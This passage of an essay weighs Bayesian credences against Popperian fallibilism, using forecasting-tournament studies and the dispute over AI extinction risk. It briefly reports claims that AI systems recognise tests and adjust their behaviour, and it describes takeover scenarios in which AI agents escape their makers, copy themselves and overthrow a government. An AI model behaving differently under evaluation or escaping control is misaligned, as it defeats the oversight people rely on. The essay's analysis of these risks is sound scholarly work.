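Yudkowsky also objects to people who remember fallibility only when it suits them. A creationist says that nobody can really know whether evolution is correct, and someone buying a lottery ticket says that you can't know he will lose. Both could say the same about any factual claim, so they have given no reason to doubt that one in particular. In *The Fallacy of Gray* (2008), he describes people who notice that nothing is black or white and conclude that all greys are the same shade. We can't be completely certain that the sun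 is mostly hydrogen and helium, or that the moon is not made of green cheese, but we should not find a sun of hydrogen and helium as doubtful as a moon of cheese. Popper had already argued that one fallible opinion can be truer than another. Credences also let people say how much more likely they think one opinion is than another.

### Falsification by Bayes' rule

Yudkowsky thinks Bayes' rule also explains what was right in Popper. In *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem* (2003), he argues that falsification is a special case of it. If a theory gives an experimental result a probability of 0.999 and its rivals give it 0.5, observing the result roughly doubles the odds in favor of the theory, while failing to observe it divides them by 500.

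- If the result occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so the odds on the theory double.
- If it does not occur, the ratio is 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, so the odds fall by a factor of 500.

If the odds start even, a success raises the credence to 67%, and a failure lowers it to 0.2%. This keeps Popper's asymmetry between confirming and refuting, but a failure is no longer final. After one failure, nine successes in similar tests would bring the odds back to about even. This suits real science better than strict refutation does, since a faulty instrument may have caused the failure. Einstein reasoned this way when he offered to bet against Miller's result.

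The asymmetry depends on the probabilities. If the rivals had given the result a probability of only 0.001, a success would have multiplied the odds by 999 and a failure would have divided them by 999. Popper would have called this a severe test. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can be sure of having run such a test on a general theory, because a theory nobody has thought of may predict the same result. Newton's theory, for example, passed tests for two centuries, and general relativity would have passed nearly all of them too.

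Comparing theories with their rivals also helps explain why the failure of Newtonian predictions for Mercury counts against Newton's theory today, but their failure for Uranus does not. *Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, from the explanatory website Arbital, which Yudkowsky helped create, attributes this difference to the rival theories available. No other theory of gravity predicted Uranus's position better, whereas Einstein's predicted Mercury's far better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis in Bayesian logic by undermining its competitors.

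This is a better account than Popper's of why physicists kept Newton's theory for so long, but it works best in hindsight. A physicist in 1900 who wanted a credence for Newton's theory would have had to guess how well theories that nobody had invented would predict Mercury's orbit. People can use Bayes' rule to compare the theories they have, but it doesn't determine how much credence to reserve for those not yet invented.

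### The Popperian reply

Popper thought that scientists should not aim for probable theories. "All planets move in ellipses" cannot be more probable than "Mars moves in an ellipse", because whenever the first is true the second is true as well. In general, the more content a theory has, the more ways it can be false. Scientists who wanted only high probability could settle for "Mars moves somehow", but scientists want theories with more content.

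Bayesians reply that a precise theory starts with a low probability but gains more when its predictions succeed. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary dialogue in which Galileo and Aristotle time a ball falling from a 45-metre tower, using a watch that shows only whole seconds. Galileo's formula gives a reading of 3 a 90% probability, while Aristotle gives each reading from 0 to 4 a 20% probability. The watch shows 3, so the odds on Galileo's theory rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Aristotle objects that one could invent hundreds of equally complicated formulas, and suggests starting odds of about a million to one against Galileo's. Even then, ten such results would bring the odds to about 3 to 1 in Galileo's favour.

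This answers only part of Popper's objection. However many balls people drop, "it takes less than five seconds" will remain at least as probable as "it takes between three and four seconds". So Popper was right that scientists want something besides probability. But credences are still useful, because people with two informative theories that contradict each other have to decide which to rely on.

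The starting odds also matter for Salmon's challenge to Popper. "Dropped stones fall" and its rival about midnight give the same probability to everything anyone has seen so far, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence favors neither. A Bayesian prefers the first because he gave it better starting odds, usually on the ground that it is simpler. Unlike Popper, he can tell people which claim to act on, but only by relying on an assumption that did not come from the evidence.

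Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher who hosts a podcast on Popperian ideas with the statistician Ben Chugg, has a different complaint. He uses Bayesian statistics in his own work, but in *Probabilities Without Measurements* he objects to credences that are not based on data. If one expert puts the chance of some invention this century at 50% and another puts it at 0.00001%, neither has given the other anything to criticise, so Masrani would rather hear their arguments.

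Masrani is not impressed by forecasters with good records either. The blogger Scott Alexander made 37 predictions for 2019 with 80% confidence, and 31 of them came true. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani says that we learn from this only about Alexander's feeling of confidence, not about the future, and that we could have learned the same from a few hundred pub quiz questions. People can measure a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing it repeatedly, but they can't do this for the next ten years, which will happen only once.

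Deutsch rejects weighing explanations against each other. In a passage that Masrani quotes, he argues that a rational person criticises the alternatives until only one good explanation survives, and that most of the work is in creating that explanation. Masrani adds that nobody could improve physics by averaging quantum mechanics and general relativity. That is true, but people can sensibly average the consequences of being wrong. Suppose a smell in the kitchen is probably the drains but might be a gas leak. The drains are the better explanation, but lighting the stove would still be foolish. Mauricio, Masrani's correspondent in the exchange, makes this point about second-best explanations, and it seems right.

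### What forecasting tournaments tested

Experiments can at least show whether credences carry information about events. The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date, and they could revise their forecasts until the question closed. The organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

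*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used these forecasts to test whether precise numbers are better than vague words. Vague words had misled President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to him that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement.

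The researchers took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They sorted the forecasts into a few broad categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became on average. They also did this for the "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year.

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
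| 2 (such as "likely" and "unlikely") | 31% worse | 562% worse |
| 3 (such as low, medium and high confidence) | 12% worse | 236% worse |
| 7 of equal width | 2% worse | 40% worse |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero. For everyone else, numbers were clearly better than two or three verbal categories but barely better than seven. The average loss from using seven categories was 2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss of 1.2% was. The study therefore gives good grounds for saying "70%" instead of "likely", but weaker grounds for an ordinary forecaster to deliberate between 70% and 72%.

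Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, asked how good forecasters change their minds. They studied 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions from the same tournament. They measured how often and how far each person updated on one set of questions, then compared accuracy on a different set. Their version of the Brier score doubles the numbers, so answering 50% every time earns 0.5. People who made small, frequent updates averaged 0.292, and people who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.432.

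When the researchers recalculated the forecasts with every update 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%, so it doesn't follow that everyone should take smaller steps. Small steps were mainly a sign of a good first forecast that needed little correction. Frequent updaters, by contrast, began no more accurate than others and pulled ahead as the questions went on. They also clicked on more news links, so they may have done better by keeping up with events.

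These results answer part of Masrani's objection. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated and tell us nothing, by giving every question the same probability and matching the overall rate at which the events happened. Atanasov and colleagues therefore also measured how well people separated the events that happened from those that did not. People who made small, frequent updates did this best, so their credences carried information about the world as well as about themselves. As for events that happen only once, which include any particular coin toss, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the view that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it counts as unique depends on the class one puts it in.

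However, the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions from their data about forecasts made several years ahead. Masrani's objection is strongest when the outcome depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, and few discoveries change the result of an election within two or three months. Long-range questions also take so long to settle that nobody can build much of a record on them. Someone who forecasts next month's events well may have better judgment about 2060 than most people, but the tournament didn't test that. This matters for the argument over whether anyone's P(doom), their credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, means anything.

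### "Strong opinions, weakly held"

Some people try to live with fallibility without using numbers. Their best-known motto comes from Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster in Silicon Valley. It appears in the title of a 1998 interview, EDUCAUSE's *Paul Saffo Interview*. Saffo explained it in a July 2008 essay, which SKMurphy's *Paul Saffo* quotes at length. He wrote that he had used it since the mid-1980s.

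In Saffo's procedure, the forecaster makes a tentative forecast from whatever information is at hand, however poor, then tries to tear it apart by looking for facts that do not fit. The forecaster learns from the failures what to look for next, makes a new forecast, and repeats the process. Saffo found that a series of lousy forecasts led to a useful one faster than waiting for complete information. This procedure is very close to Popper's guessing and criticising.

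The motto is less clear than the procedure. The economist Eva Vivalt has pointed out that "strong opinions" could mean at least four things. Someone with a strong opinion about next year's inflation might:

- think it almost certain to fall between 2.9% and 3.1%;
- argue for a figure forcefully;
- state precisely what they believe, for example an 80% chance that it will be between 2% and 4%;
- simply have a view, even one that allows for almost any figure.

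The first of these readings of the motto is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Someone who is 99% confident in an opinion, and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right, should still be about 96% confident. If she gives up her opinion then, either she is overreacting or 99% confidence was never justified.

Cedric Chin, who writes the business site Commoncog, tried the motto at work between 2013 and 2016 and gave up on it. In *‘Strong Opinions, Weakly Held’ Doesn't Work That Well*, he says that people who know only the slogan use it to defend bad opinions loudly, and then to excuse themselves when the evidence goes against them. Saffo's actual procedure has a different problem, which is that it gives no guidance on small pieces of evidence. Chin imagines a company that enters part of the market for self-service checkouts in the belief that its customers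 are lucrative and easy to serve. Over several months, its managers notice a rival's brochure in a client's office, a hint from an industry group, and more competition for contracts, all signs that the market is overcrowded. No single sign is enough to make them switch from one strong opinion to another. Chin advised putting a probability on the belief, setting a date for checking it, and asking how much one would bet on it.

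In April 2026 he changed his mind and told readers to ignore the essay. He now recommends committing to an opinion and stating expectations that events could contradict. He takes this approach from the data-frame theory, a psychological account of how experts make sense of situations. Before entering the market, the managers might write down that they expect no more than two rivals for any contract, and they would have to reconsider if five turned up.

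This brings Chin close to Popper, who wanted scientists to say in advance what would count against a theory. It also makes it harder for the managers to explain away the rivals afterwards. But Chin acknowledges that it is hard to know which expectations to set, and badly chosen ones would bring back his original problem. For example, if the managers set expectations about contracts, a brochure on a client's table would not violate them, though it should still make the managers a little less confident.

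## Fallibilism in the dispute over AI risk

Estimates of P(doom) run from far below 1% to above 95%, and people at both ends appeal to fallibilism. Those who fear an AI catastrophe remind people who dismiss it that they could be mistaken, and their critics say the same to people who are sure that AI will kill us all.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

An argument that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the earth. If scientists calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, that figure holds only if their reasoning is sound. With X for the catastrophe, the full probability is:

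P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term of the sum is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%, a million times the scientists' figure. A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not a harsh assumption, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

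The formula also lowers very high estimates. Someone might argue that doom is 99% likely. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and doom is 10% likely if it is, the overall probability is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a billion | 1% | 10% | about 0.1% |
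| One in a billion | 1% | one in a million | about one in 90 million |
| 99% | 20% | 10% | about 81% |
| 99% | 20% | 50% | about 89% |

Fallibilism implies that the chance of a flaw in an argument is never zero, but it doesn't help estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. The first two rows differ only in that risk. For the collider, physicists had a separate argument that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the earth. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

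### "You cannot rule it out"

Some people avoid this difficulty by assuming that any risk they cannot rule out deserves a substantial probability. David Thorstad objects to this habit in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). When a critic says that a dramatic claim about the future lacks evidence, its defenders often answer that it surely deserves a probability of 1%, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are enormous.

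Thorstad's main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of extinction is very high now but will soon fall and stay low for perhaps a million years. Much of the supposed value of preventing extinction depends on this hypothesis, because survivors of one catastrophe might otherwise soon die in another. He splits the strong version into four claims: the risk is 10–20% this century, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low. If each claim had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be one in 10,000.

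Thorstad also invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols. Nobody can rule that out either, but he would readily give it a probability below 10^−100.

Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works. Thorstad had called the case for the time of perils inconclusive, but an inconclusive case can still justify a credence of 1%. Both philosophers are right, because a lack of proof does not establish that a probability is negligible or that it is 1%.

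We cannot rule out an AI catastrophe, but that alone is no reason to worry about AI more than about anything else we cannot rule out. People who want others to worry more about AI need evidence about AI, and some of them offer it. For example, Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour. That gives a specific reason to doubt a reassuring test result.

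### Errors that nobody survives

Fallibilists usually advise people to try things, find their mistakes and correct them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in "Existential Risks" (2002) that this advice fails for disasters that would end humanity, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". An AI that had killed everyone could not be repaired the way a company repairs a faulty chatbot after releasing it, because nobody would be left to do the work.

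In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch rejects the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe. He argues that halting progress is dangerous too, because the next plague or asteroid may arrive before people have learned how to stop it. This argument is strong against halting progress in general but weaker against delaying one technology for a while, since doctors and astronomers can keep working in the meantime, though without whatever help the delayed AI could have given them.

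Christiano argues for a delay of this limited kind in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview. He says AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A government or company can lift such a pause if it turns out to be a mistake, so Popper's preference for reversible steps counts in its favour, provided that rivals also pause and that the pause ends.

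### Does P(doom) mean anything?

Anyone weighing the benefits and harms of a pause needs some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. In 2024 Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, asked Masrani and Chugg for their P(doom). Chugg declined to give one, saying any number would be a hunch that changed from day to day and he would not bet on it. He was more willing to estimate the probability of asteroid impacts, because astronomers have counted asteroids and can explain their orbits, whereas nobody has a good statistical model of geopolitics. Masrani also declined, and put extinction by superintelligent AI in the same category as the Rapture.

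Shapira then asked whether the next hundred years seemed to them like a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said solid, but admitted when asked that he would not have said so at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis. So Masrani does have stronger and weaker expectations about one-off events, and evidence changes them. His comparison with the Rapture also conveys a very low credence without a figure.

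Masrani and Chugg have a stronger case when they ask for the reasons behind a number, since nobody can check whether 5% is a better estimate of P(doom) than 7%. But *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that people who manage risks often have only imprecise and contested probabilities, which they derive from experts' qualitative judgements. They still have to choose what to do, and doing nothing is one of the options.

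Numerical estimates can also show where people disagree. In November 2026, Christiano told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", a warning that Field (2026) covered for Forbes Australia in *‘Sock puppets’*. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano means by a takeover that AI systems pursue their own goals and humans can no longer stop them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano puts the chance of this in the next year at about 10%.

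In the interview with Patel, Christiano also gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, companies will within a year have an AI able to overthrow the government. If a takeover requires such an AI, and both figures assume the same conditions, he must think a takeover about 30% likely once one exists. A critic who thinks AI progress will stall can therefore dispute the one-in-three estimate, while one who thinks powerful AI will be easy to control can dispute the 30%.

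### Prophecy and predictable outcomes

Deutsch's followers object more strongly to detailed forecasts. Their favourite target is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI companies automate their own research until they build superintelligence. In one of the two endings, the superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030. Brett Hall, an Australian podcaster who popularises Deutsch's ideas, attacked the scenario in a series of videos. He and others call it prophecy, relying on Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

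Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not present the story as certain. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. They also said much more about how fast discoveries would come than about what they would be, and Popper's argument does not rule out forecasts of pace. But the critics are right to distrust the detail, because every added event makes the whole story less likely, even if it makes the story more vivid.

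Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer the charge of prophecy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without being able to predict where each molecule will go. Similarly, someone playing Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves.

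The examples of melting ice and Stockfish are a good answer to the claim that nobody could predict doom, but they do not show that Yudkowsky and Soares have predicted it correctly. We know from well-tested physics that ice melts, and from a huge number of games how good Stockfish is. Nobody has watched a superintelligent AI compete with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to argue that such an AI would acquire goals its makers did not intend, that these goals would bring it into conflict with humans, and that it would win. If each step were 90% likely given the ones before, the conclusion would be about 73% likely. That would be a terrible risk, but it falls well short of the certainty in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

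### Could a mind be superhuman in kind?

Deutsch has a more ambitious reason to doubt that anyone will build a mind humans cannot match. He holds that humans are universal explainers, beings that can in principle create and understand any explanation. He compares minds to general-purpose computers, which can all run the same programs given enough time and memory, so a supercomputer differs from a laptop only in speed and capacity. Similarly, an AI might think faster or remember more than a person, but it could never have an idea that was permanently beyond human understanding. People could also use computers to make up for their lack of speed and memory.

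Even if Deutsch is right, speed and numbers may be enough to make AI dangerous. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Deutsch himself says that people fail because they do not know enough "in time".

In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a prominent writer on AI risk, follows Christiano in imagining that a group of AI agents escapes from the company that built it, makes billions of copies of itself, seizes the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrows the US government. He takes this scenario seriously, and it needs no new kind of mind. People might understand every step and still be too slow to stop it. Häggström writes that "nothing is certain", but he thinks the possibility of a sudden acceleration in AI is worth taking very seriously.

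Some of Deutsch's followers add that an AI able to create explanations would be a person, and would surpass humans in morality as it surpassed them in science. These followers would treat it as a colleague instead of trying to control it. But on Deutsch's account all humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything, and this has not made them good. He himself worries about humans with evil ideologies and weapons of mass destruction. The hope that the same ability would make an AI good is a guess, and people who guessed wrong might have no chance to correct their mistake.

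### Do language models only remix?

Deutsch's followers often say that language models only remix their training data, whereas people create new explanations. On 24 September 2025, Deutsch and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed how to test whether an AI has general intelligence, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman imagined a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling general relativity with quantum theory, and could explain how it found the solution and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him that the model had general intelligence.

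The best evidence so far comes from mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades.

The following month Anthropic described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. A member of staff who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed each other's work. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the 41.6% mathematicians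 had previously reached. Claude's procedure looks a lot like Popper's guessing and criticising.

On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Several independent checkers have accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In a note quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the work from a simpler case to the right analogous one, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof builds on a method that had settled a related problem using multiplicity, a property with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with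 the decisive idea for imitating multiplicity.

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat what people already know. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) had sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Someone who still believes that models only remix could put the Riemann proof in the second group, since it draws on ideas from across number theory. But Einstein also built general relativity with geometry that Bernhard Riemann and others had worked out decades earlier. If every new combination of old ideas is a remix, humans remix too. No discovery could then count against the claim that models only remix, and a follower of Popper should find that embarrassing.

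Deutsch's own view holds up better. He says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations" (quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). Humans chose the problems in all three cases. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August, Claude chose its own route and reached a result nobody had asked for, but it was working on a problem that someone else had set.

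Deutsch's test also requires the AI to explain its solution. Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the Riemann proof from end to end. Alpöge and Claude's prose draft runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Maier expects mathematicians to simplify it greatly. The proof may well be within human understanding, as Deutsch would predict, though human readers are still far behind the AI.

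An AI can be dangerous without choosing its own problems. Many safety researchers fear an AI that pursues a badly chosen goal with great skill, and it matters little to them whether the AI or its makers chose the goal.

### How far forecasters misjudged AI

Forecasters had not expected the Riemann proof so soon. Mowshowitz notes that in July the forecasting site Metaculus still projected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it projected one in about 2035, though many users do not keep their forecasts up to date. Popper would not have been surprised that people mistimed a discovery. But his argument gives no reason to expect AI to advance more slowly than forecast, or the surprises to be harmless.

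The Forecasting Research Institute has studied such errors more systematically. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risks of various catastrophes. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. In 2025 the institute checked the participants' short-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. The superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to a result as good as the actual one, and the experts 21.4%.

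So the group that worried less about AI had also underestimated it more. This doesn't show that the worried experts are right about extinction. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term risk, and an AI can be very good at mathematics without being hostile or hard to control.

The errors matter most for people whose low estimates relied on slow progress. Suppose a superforecaster sees a 20% chance that her reasons for estimating a 0.38% risk of extinction are wrong, and puts the risk at 5% if they are. Ord and colleagues' formula gives a new estimate of 0.0038 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1.3%. Most of that comes from the 5%, which she would have to defend with arguments about AI.
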